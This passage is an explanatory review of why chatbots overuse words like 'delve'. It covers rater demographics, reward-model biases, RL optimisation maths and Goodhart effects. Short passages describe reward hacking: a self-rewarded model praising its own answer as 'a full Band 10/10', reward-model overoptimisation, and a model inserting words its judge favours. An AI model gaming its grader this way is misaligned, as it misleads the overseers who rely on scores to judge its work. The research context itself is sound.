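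The evidence on regional usage is mixed. In their first study, Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most varieties, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) checked "delve into" in a large collection of online news. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian countries and territories, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. However, Hern had business English in mind, which news may not reflect.

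In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for Nigerian influence in the models themselves. Scale AI, which supplies human raters, closed its platform to Nigerian workers in March 2024, between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi considered it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI's services, which would mean that Nigerians had helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1.

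The study compared how often two-word sequences appeared in the models' answers and in Nigerian and American texts. It measured distance on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Both base models were closer to Nigerian English than to American English by the same margin, 0.0149. Later training raised the margin to 0.0182 for Llama 2 and lowered it to 0.0133 for Llama 3.1. Chooi expected this pattern, but the shifts are tiny, and both trained models were farther from Nigerian English than their base models were. The Nigerian and American texts also covered different kinds of writing.

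Chooi's counts for "delve" and its forms are too small to settle the matter:

| Text | Uses of "delve" | Total two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 |
| American English | 22 | 7,004,385 |
| Llama 2, before and after later training | 1, then 7 | 256,597, then 223,695 |
| Llama 3.1, before and after later training | 2, then 12 | 243,634, then 243,718 |

The Nigerian rate is about four times the American one, as Hern's idea requires, but the Nigerian figure is based on five uses. Llama 3.1, which probably had no Nigerian raters, used "delve" more often after training than Llama 2 did. Chooi drew no conclusion about the word's origin.

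#### Age

Juzek and Ward also consider whether the raters' age matters. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared. Younger people often lead changes in language, so models may have learned a trend early and accelerated it. This explanation accounts for the earlier rise, which regional English alone does not. But the participants in the rating experiment averaged 30 years old, and the researchers did not compare younger and older raters.

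#### Skimming

A rushed rater may treat certain words as a sign of quality, because an unfamiliar scientific abstract is hard to judge and words like "nuanced" or "multifaceted" immediately suggest careful thought. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters took a similar shortcut when judging summaries that contained copied text. Juzek and Ward cite research in which evaluators gave more weight to style than content, and note that many companies' raters are underpaid and rushed.

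Readers' expertise may also affect what they notice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked writing experts and college-educated general readers to judge imitations of well-known authors. When models imitated an author from instructions and examples alone, the experts' ratings of style and overall quality correlated at 0.64. After fine-tuning on the author's books, which removed many typical signs of AI writing, the correlation fell to 0.39. For general readers it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. The study suggests that the experts had been marking down texts that sounded like AI, and that general readers may rely more on grammar, clarity and flow. Nonspecialists who rate scientific prose might rely on similar surface features, though the study didn't test that.

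*Narrative Flattening* (2026) mentions another proposal, that raters systematically prefer familiar text. This could explain why models return to conventional phrasing, but it explains the overuse of "delve" less well, since the word was rare in every collection of human writing that Juzek and Ward searched.

Skimming explains the most with the fewest assumptions, because it doesn't require raters from any one region or generation. It is also easy to test. Researchers could show the same pairs of responses to people from several regions and age groups, and give half of each group a strict time limit. If the preference grew under time pressure in every group, skimming would be the better explanation.

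### Whose preferences should count?

A developer who trains on human feedback wants to give people answers they like. If raters truly prefer "nuanced," a model that uses the word more often has learned their preference. Whether that is a fault depends on who reads the answers. Juzek and Ward point out that most criticism of words like "delve" comes from the Global North, while many raters live in the Global South.

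The dispute became public in April 2024, when the American investor Paul Graham posted that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. According to Ugwuanyi, the post got more than 17 million views. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and had used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT. One said that people who learn English mainly from books often use "written-first" words. Ugwuanyi argues that critics treated American usage as the standard and all other usage as suspicious.

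These replies are a good reason not to treat every word that annoys American readers as an error, but they don't mean that a model should use "delve" without limit. A person who likes the word in a formal essay may still tire of it in every other answer. A rater usually compares two answers to one prompt, so they can't see how often the word appeared in the previous hundred answers. Raters and users with the same taste could therefore still disagree about the finished model.

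Juzek and Ward suggest that developers could recruit a wider range of raters or rebalance the data afterward. Recruiting more widely would help if the preference comes from raters' regional English or age, but would do little if hurried raters everywhere use the same shortcut.

The preferred words also change. In their first study, Juzek and Ward repeated the abstract-writing task with the newer GPT-4o-mini and found that "delves" had fallen from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" had risen from 60 to 1,049. They suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have turned against "delve," although their method could also have produced the change. *Beyond Via* (2026) likewise found that newer models had mostly stopped using "delve" and "intricate." A developer who suppresses a few notorious words may leave the underlying preference in place, and the model can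 then overuse other words.

### Overused words in 34 languages

Most of this research concerns scientific English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, extended it to news. The study built on automated measures that Juzek, Ming and Hernandez had developed. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini completed up to 100,000 sentences from news published in 2020 and 2021. Juzek compared the model's completions with the original endings and ranked words by how much more often the model used them. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the original endings.

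Words with similar meanings were overused in unrelated languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize," "stress" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" were on the lists for 20 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" or "groundbreaking" for 18.

Journalists also seem to be using these words more. Juzek tracked the 20 most overused words in each language and found that their combined frequency rose by an average of 15.1% between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The frequency of comparison words, which the model and human writers used equally often, fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, with the largest rise in Romanian, at 88.9%, but less common in eight, including Persian and Japanese. The mix of news sites in the collection changed over time, which could explain some of these changes.

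*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes one way the overlap between languages could arise. If preference training creates the habit and most preference data is in English, the words a model overuses in other languages should be translations of the words it overuses in English, or similarly formal words. The recurrence of "emphasize" fits this prediction, but it would fit equally well if the habit came from English examples in SFT or from pretraining data that is mostly English.

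The pattern also varies among companies. Juzek's English word ranking for GPT correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only at 0.46 with that for Google's Gemini. The overlap could exist because human raters everywhere share a taste, and it could be only partial because each company's data and graders differ. We can't tell from the study how much raters contributed in any language, because it compares a finished chat model with human writing and includes no version from before preference training.

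## What reward models learn about words and style

Anyone with a copy of a reward model can give it two answers and compare the scores. Researchers have done this with open reward models to find out which words and styles raise a score and whether those preferences come from raters' choices.

### From a slight imbalance to a rule

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that answers with jargon won 54.4% of comparisons in training data. A reward model could learn from this to give jargon a bonus of about 0.18 points. The raters still chose the plain answer nearly half the time, but a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. If two answers are otherwise equal, a model with this bonus will therefore score the one with jargon higher every time.

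Real answers also differ in other ways that can outweigh the bonus, so a small bonus decides more comparisons when those differences are small. Suppose the other differences shift the score gap at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The answer with jargon then wins about 64% of comparisons. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points, it wins about 96%.

A reward model can also favor certain words where raters would not have. If raters preferred jargon mainly in answers to technical questions, the model can still give a higher score to an answer about children's bedtimes because it contains jargon.

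### Testing one feature at a time

To test for such preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for five features: jargon, length, list formatting, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They made each pair by having a language model rewrite an answer twice. For jargon, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer with more technical terms, and then rewrote the technical version in plain language. The researchers compared the two rewrites and set the original aside.

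The second rewrite controls for unintended changes. When a language model rewrites an answer, it may also smooth the grammar or reorganize the text, and a reward model might prefer the result for those reasons. Because GPT-4o rewrote both versions in the pair, both should contain such changes, and their effects on the scores should largely cancel out.

Changes that come with the jargon itself don't cancel out. GPT-4o had instructions to change nothing else when it made answers longer, but its instructions for adding jargon had no such limit and called for text suited to technical readers. In the paper's example, the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The technical version is harder to read and adds the claim that exercise promotes "adipocyte lipolysis," the breakdown of fat in cells.

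Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the grader prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the grader and the human majority prefer different versions

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If people prefer the jargon version in two pairs out of ten, and the reward model prefers it in two other pairs, both have a skew of 20%. But they disagree on four pairs, so miscalibration is 40%.

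The researchers tested four open reward models on 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgments of each pair. People chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The reward models didn't favor jargon overall, but they chose against it far less often than people did. Their miscalibration on jargon, the rate at which they disagreed with people, was over 50%. A model that chose jargon equally often but independently of people's choices would disagree with them about 49% of the time, so these models did no better than chance.

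A reward model can have a high skew and still match people's preferences. The reward models chose the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people favored it about as much, and the reward models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of pairs. Length was more of a problem, because the reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and people preferred it only 33.7% of the time.

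Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in a feature between two answers with which answer was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. People slightly tended to reject the answer with more of a feature, while the reward model tended to choose it.

#### Did the training data cause these preferences?

The jargon results help explain the 54.4% figure. If people reject jargon in most counterfactual pairs, its slight advantage in ordinary preference data probably came from something that accompanied it, such as accuracy or detail. But the two groups of raters judged different answers, and GPT-4o may have used more jargon than the answers in the training data.

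The reward models' preference for longer answers is harder to explain by an imbalance in the training data. In the 2,500 training pairs that the researchers sampled, the correlation between length and raters' choices was about the same as in the counterfactual pairs, where people usually rejected the longer version. Retraining the models on pairs in which the altered version lost reduced the preference, which shows that preference data can change it but not where it came from. It may have come from the language model that each reward model started from.

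### Scoring every possible one-token answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used answers one token long, so they didn't need to rewrite any. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for reward models that started from Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those that started from Meta's Llama 3 family, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

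The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and ranked high on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. They included the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Eight of the ten gave their highest score to a form of "love," one to "LIFE" and one to "freedom." These are the top five words for half of the models, with variations in capitals and spacing combined:

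| Reward model | Started from | Highest-scoring words, in order |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2 | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope |
| Skywork v0.2, 27 billion | Gemma 2 | love, joy, happiness, life, bliss |
| GRM, 3 billion | Llama 3.2 | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination |
| Skywork v0.2, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | life, love, disputed, opinion, imagination |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | Llama 3 | love, happiness, life, possibility, harmony |

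"Sonder" ranks surprisingly near the top. The writer John Koenig coined it in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid and complex as one's own. It scored well as an answer to both "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever." That makes it the closest example in these results to a proxy word preference, in which a word scores well whatever the question, though two questions are a very small test.

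Small differences in form also affected scores. The smaller GRM model gave "LOVE" 4.56 points and "love" at most 4.34. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies people would choose "LOVE" about 55% of the time, which is close to the figure for jargon.

#### How much the models disagree

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. They had the ten reward models rank more than 7,000 of the site's items as answers to a similar question. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On average, τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the site's visitors. Ignoring ties, two reward models would put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model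 and the visitors would do so about 65% of the time.

Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors' first choice, "Universe," had an average rank of 320 among the models. The visitors don't represent people in general, and they saw pictures of the items, so some disagreement between them and the models is reasonable. But the reward models all scored the same text, so these differences don't explain why the models disagreed with each other.

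Words can also lose points by association. "Black people" ranked around 203rd among the visitors but 6,591st on average among the models, and "homosexuals" was near the bottom of one model's vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers, so reward models learn to penalize the words themselves. If so, a penalty for these words can arise in the same way as a bonus for jargon, because the network raises or lowers a word's score based on the text that surrounded it.

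#### Scores for common words

More common words also tended to score higher. This could simply be because pleasant words are more common in English, and a pleasant word is a sensible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a control for sentiment, using dictionaries in which experts had rated words as positive or negative. These are the numbers of reward models, out of ten, that gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words:

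| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Controlling for word frequency removed most of the effect for "best" and some of it for "greatest." The remaining effect is probably weak, because the two questions are nearly identical and the models scored tokens very similarly on them. For "worst," the effect became slightly more widespread. This makes sense because common words tend to be pleasant, which puts them at a disadvantage as answers to that question, and the control removes that disadvantage.

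Christian and colleagues suggest that this preference for common words carries over from pretraining, where a model learns to give them a higher probability, and that it may contribute to generic writing. But some uncommon words, such as "felicity" and "sonder", still score very well.

#### What a one-word answer can show

Reward models learn from whole answers, so a single token is very unlike what they usually score. One of the ten models gave its second-highest score to the special marker for the end of a text, which no reader would accept as an answer. A high score for "freedom" on its own also doesn't show that adding the word to a paragraph would raise the paragraph's score.

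Christian and colleagues tested longer answers using a program that starts from a string and repeatedly swaps in tokens likely to raise or lower the score. On the smaller GRM model, "LOVE" inside the double asterisks that mark bold type scored 9.05, about twice as much as the word alone. When the question no longer asked for one word, an ungrammatical string that praised "authentic Love" and ended with cheers to a friend scored 9.68. Some of the one-word preferences therefore carry over to longer text, but these strings are not real answers either.

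### Preferences inherited from the base model

The same developer trained both GRM models in the table on the same preference data. One ranked "love" first and the other "freedom," and the obvious difference was that one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. Across all ten models, the choice of base model could account for about 27% of the variation in how much their rankings differed.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They used two categories of words from psychology. "Agency" words, such as "freedom," "success" and "ability," concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love," "family" and "friendship," concern relationships. The same ten reward models ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions. In various wordings, half of the questions asked for the best thing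 and half for the worst.

On the positive questions, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized. The top ten tokens averaged five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

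#### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The researchers next compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the nouns. They tested both the versions with only pretraining and the versions trained to follow instructions. Both versions showed the same split, so it existed before the instruction training and before anyone trained a reward model.

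They also searched the whole shared vocabulary, without choosing any words in advance. The method borrows from Direct Preference Optimization, which expresses a reward as the ratio of two models' probabilities for an answer. Llama can therefore stand in for a version of Gemma that someone has trained on an unknown reward, and the ratio shows which tokens that reward would favor. The plain ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the token's average probability:

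score(token) = ½ × (p + q) × ln(q / p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 50% of the time, the score is 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48. A token that both models give a probability of around one in a billion scores almost nothing, even if one probability is many times the other.

For the instruction-trained versions, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting symbol scored lower. The researchers repeated the comparison with larger models, up to 70 billion parameters for Llama and 27 billion for Gemma. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations.

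#### Does preference training remove it?

Differences between published reward models could still come from how their developers trained them. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using the same preference data and settings, and tested them every 1,000 training steps.

During training on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, and stabilized about a third of the way through without closing. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely overcome it.

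That number is not a general threshold, because reward models that started from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. The two published GRM models also kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developer used a method meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and that method may also preserve the base model's preferences.

The controlled runs are the best evidence that a grader can favor words for reasons unrelated to its raters. They make it harder to blame raters when a finished model overuses a word, because two reward models trained on the same choices can score that word differently. The KL penalty offers limited protection because it keeps the policy close to a reference model that may have inherited the same preference. However, the study measured answers to questions about values and didn't test whether a base model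 passes on a preference for "nuanced" or "delve" in ordinary prose.

### Higher scores for the style of particular models

A reward model could also pick up a style from its preference data, because language models wrote many of the answers in it. If raters often preferred one model's answers, the reward model may have learned to recognize that model's style as well as the quality of its answers.

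Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for this effect in five reward models. They needed a measure of how typical a text is of a particular language model. Since a language model gives high probability to text that resembles its own writing, they used the following calculation:

typicality of a text for model m = (log probability per byte under m) − (median log probability per byte under the other models)

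Models split text into tokens in different ways, so dividing by the number of bytes makes them comparable. Subtracting the median corrects for the fact that simple, conventional text is easy for every model to predict. Suppose an answer averages −0.50 per byte under one Qwen model and the median for the other models is −0.56. Its typicality for that Qwen model is +0.06, so it resembles that model's writing more than the others'.

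Fein and colleagues calculated typicality for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, written by 24 language models. For each reward model, they then measured the rank correlation between an answer's typicality and its score. Ignoring the sign, the correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12, but those for individual language models were as large as 0.37. These are the correlations for four of the ten:

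| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | −0.11 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in score ranks is associated with style. The estimate is about 1% for a typical correlation of 0.1 and 14% for the largest correlation. DeBERTa, an older reward model, had a negative correlation (−0.23) with the style of Gemma-2-9B.

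All five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B, including the two that started from Llama. Skywork-Qwen-8B started from Qwen3-8B, but its correlation with that model's style was only 0.06. The reward models were therefore not simply favoring the writing of their own base models. Their shared preference is more likely to come from similar training data or from something about the answers themselves.

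Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as style contaminating the reward, but quality could explain some of them. Qwen2.5-7B is much more capable than Qwen2.5-0.5B, so answers that resemble its writing may be clearer or more accurate, in which case a good reward model should score them higher. The contrast between the two Qwen models fits this explanation, but Gemma-3-12B is also capable, and answers in its style had no such advantage.

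The measure also can't show which features of a style matter, because a text's probability depends on its word choice, sentence structure, formatting and content. A better test would rewrite the same answers in the styles of two models, without changing the content, and check that readers consider the versions equally good. If a reward model still scored one version higher, replacing individual words could show whether vocabulary was responsible.

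## How optimization turns a slight preference into a habit

A bonus of a tenth of a point for a word seldom decides which of two answers scores higher, because other differences between the answers usually affect the score more. But over the many comparisons made in training, differences unrelated to the word largely cancel out, while a bonus that always favors the same word adds up. For the simplest training methods, we can calculate how common the word becomes.

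### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that gets the highest average adjusted reward:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / start(y))]

The sum covers every possible answer y to a prompt, and start(y) is the answer's probability under the model where training began. The best policy, which Direct Preference Optimization also relies on, is:

policy(y) = start(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

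Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that no other policy does better, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into J. Most terms cancel, leaving:

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π from policy)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals the policy above.

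Now suppose that the grader adds d points to any answer containing a certain word, and that answers with and without the word otherwise have the same range of scores. Every answer with the word gains an extra factor of e^(d/β). The odds of using the word, meaning the share of answers with it divided by the share without it, therefore change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

In the rating experiment by Juzek and Ward, participants chose the text with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly that preference would have d = ln(0.524 / 0.476), or 0.096. If the word starts out in 1 of every 1,000 answers, the best policy uses it this often:

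| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.26% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 0.68% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 10.9% |

Halving β or doubling the bonus squares the multiplier, so the same slight preference can be invisible under one setting and obvious under another. At β = 0.02, a policy that uses the word in 10.9% of answers receives an average penalty of only about 0.008 points, less than the 0.010 points it gains in bonuses.

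The figures in this example do not describe any real model. The 52.4% comes from texts that differed in many words, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. Developers often rescale rewards before training, which changes the ratio of d to β, and they usually stop training before the policy reaches its optimum.

With no penalty, the formula has no balance point. The best policy would then give only the highest-scoring answers, so even a tiny bonus could put the word in every answer where it fits. In recipes that set β to zero, the length of training and the size of each update limit how often the word appears.

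### Picking the best of many answers

A simpler way to optimize is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores each one. Developers can show the highest-scoring answer to a user or save it as an example for SFT.

If the answers are otherwise equal, a favored word decides the winner whenever at least one answer contains it:

share of winners with the word = 1 − (1 − p)^n

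Here p is the share of ordinary answers that contain the word. With p at 0.1% and n at 64, the word appears in about 6.2% of the winners. If the developer trains the model to reproduce those winners and then repeats the procedure, the word appears in about 98% of the new winners.

This calculation assumes that the answers otherwise tie, so a bonus of any size decides the winner. Real answers seldom tie exactly, so the size of the bonus matters a great deal. If scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the best of 64 answers is chosen each time, a bonus of 0.096 points raises the share of winners containing the word from 0.1% to only about 0.15%. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the share rises to about 0.66%.

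### Training on differences within a group

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes several rollouts for the same prompt, and the algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

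Suppose eight rollouts get the same score, except that one contains a favored word and earns a bonus of ε. Its score is ⅞ε above the group mean, and the standard deviation is about 0.33ε. Dividing the first by the second cancels ε, so the rollout's advantage is about 2.65 whether ε is 0.1 or 0.001. The other seven rollouts each get about −0.38. In a group of 16, the one rollout with the word would get about 3.87. In practice, programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a bonus far smaller than that constant has little effect.

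Some variants, including Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the same group of eight, a bonus of 0.096 then produces an advantage of 0.084, and a bonus of 0.001 produces an advantage of about 0.0009.

Even with the division, other differences between rollouts can mask the word's effect. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same bonus of 0.096 adds only about 0.17 to a rollout's advantage. This suggests that a word preference could become more influential late in training. Once all eight rollouts are accurate and complete, style accounts for more of the remaining differences in score, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation enlarges them.

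#### A word must appear before it can earn a reward

The grader scores only what the policy writes. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration, the range of behavior a model tries during training, determines what the reward can act on.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model on 2,400 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for 38,400 in all. If word frequencies stayed at their starting rates, a word found in 1 of 1,000 answers would appear in about 38 rollouts in a run of that size, while a word found in one in a million would have less than a 4% chance of appearing even once. Even if a grader strongly favored the rarer word, the model might never produce it and so never be rewarded for it. This is one reason a reward model's highest-scoring tokens don't predict which words a finished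 model will overuse.

Once the word appears, its growth depends on how common it already is. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how an update changes the probability of an answer y. Leaving out the sampling noise and a correction factor, it is:

change in π(y) ∝ π(y) × Σ π(y′) × K(y, y′) × A(y′)

A(y′) is the advantage of another answer y′, and K(y, y′) measures how strongly learning from y′ affects y. Because π(y) multiplies the whole expression, answers that are already common can gain the most.

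In the simplest model, each step changes the word's frequency p in proportion to p × (1 − p) × d. The change is about 250 times as large when half the answers contain the word as when 1 in 1,000 does. It shrinks again as p approaches 100%, because when all eight rollouts contain the word, they all receive the bonus and none gains an advantage from it. Plotted over training, p stays nearly flat for a long time, climbs steeply and then levels off. A developer who checks only during the flat stretch could easily conclude that the word isn't a problem.

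#### Words that spread without a bonus

A word can also be reinforced because it appears in a good answer by chance. If only one of eight rollouts is correct and it contains "gremlin," the update reinforces "gremlin" along with the correct reasoning. Over many prompts, these accidents should largely cancel out, since wrong answers contain the word too. But early chance reinforcement can make the word more common, which gives the policy more chances to be rewarded for using it.

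Zhong's experiment shows how much chance can matter. The model rated its own answers from 0 to 9 with no criteria, and the rating became the reward. Zhong ran the training 60 times, 30 with each of two ways of asking for the rating. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet each developed a somewhat different style. One produced hyphenated nonsense, another wrote about loving the universe, and another earned high ratings by describing its own answer as "a full Band 10/10." Because the grader changed along with the policy, small differences could grow more than they would with a fixed reward model. The results come from a toy project with a 2-billion-parameter model, but they are a reason not to assume that an odd verbal habit has a specific cause in the raters.

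Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied a case in which the reward doesn't depend on wording. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, and models trained this way sometimes fill their written reasoning with strange or seemingly nonsensical language. Koller proved that this drift can grow without limit under RLVR but not under supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This makes sense because SFT penalizes departures from the example text, while a program that checks only the result gives full reward to any wording that leads to it. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose when the base model couldn't already be led to do the task.

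Removing a word bonus therefore doesn't guarantee a stable vocabulary. Koller also proved that any limit on the drift limits the expected reward. The proof concerns training with program checks, so it doesn't show that correcting a judge's preference for one word would make the model less capable.

### Why the habit spreads to other settings

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can also change the answers to other prompts. The term K in the equation above also covers this case, since y and y′ can be answers to different prompts. K is large if learning from one answer strongly affects the other, and close to zero if the two have nothing in common.

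The transfer rate gives a rough idea of how much a word preference spreads to new settings. It is the change in a word's log odds in a new setting divided by the change in the setting where training rewarded the word. If training raises the log odds by 3 in the rewarded setting, the odds there multiply by about 20. With a transfer rate of one third, the log odds in the new setting rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A word that started in 1% of answers in the rewarded setting and 0.1% in the new one would rise to about 17% and 0.27%. OpenAI observed that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which corresponds to a transfer rate close to 1.

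Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Using a certain word is a simple example of a trait. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures responsible.

Varied training could favor a general habit over a specialized skill. If a fixed amount of training is divided equally among ten tasks, a habit that earns the same bonus in all of them gets 10% of the total push directly in each task. With a transfer rate of 0.5, it also gets half of the other 90%, for a total of 55%. A skill that helps in only one task gets 10%. With 100 tasks, the habit still gets about 50%, but the skill gets only 1%.

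This argument applies to a word only if the bonus is similar across tasks. A judge may favor "nuanced" in essays, medical answers and code reviews alike, in which case training on all three would reinforce a general habit of using the word. If the judge rewards it in essays but penalizes it in code reviews, the training updates partly cancel, and the policy may learn to use it only in essays.

*Physics of RL* uses a related toy model to study a more worrying trait, reasoning about how to get a high reward. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it becomes dominant. To pick up a favored word, however, the policy doesn't need to represent a grader at all. It only has to write the word and receive a higher score.

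Transfer can also be useful. In 2026, OpenAI trained models on realistic situations designed to encourage traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, in fields including health, science and education. On most of more than 50 independent benchmarks, these models did better than models given the same amount of other training. Verbal habits carry over to new settings by the same process, so a developer who wants good behavior to carry over can't simply switch that process off.

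### Four ways a measure can fail

The calculations so far describe how a word becomes common. Whether the answers also get worse depends on why the score diverges from their quality. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect in 2018, and word preferences can involve more than one of them.

In causal Goodhart, a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that changing one may therefore not affect the other. For example, adding jargon to a mistaken answer doesn't make it accurate. Causal Goodhart probably best describes how word preferences first arise in many graders.

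Regressional Goodhart happens when the score equals the quality plus some unrelated error, so training that selects for high scores selects for both the quality and the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates won't usually be the best players.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then:

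real share of an above-average score = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The formula also holds approximately when the error is confined to a narrow range, as it roughly is with a small word bonus. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and half the answers contain a word worth 0.096 points. The variances are 0.25 and about 0.0023, so when an answer scores above average, about 99% of the difference reflects quality on average. This grader would still measure quality well, even though training a model against it could make the word very common.

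Under these assumptions, more optimization never makes the answers worse on average, though it improves them less than the score suggests. A decline requires something else. One possible cause is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads the policy to produce answers so unusual that the normal relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, a reward model may have been trained on answers with one or two favored words, but never on answers with twenty. The ungrammatical string about "authentic Love" that Christian and colleagues found is an extreme case, while an occasional extra "nuanced" is well within the normal range.

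In the remaining kind, adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure. This would apply if a model worked out which words its judge favored and inserted them for that reason. Ordinary word drift doesn't need this explanation, since training updates alone can give the policy the habit.

### Over-optimization

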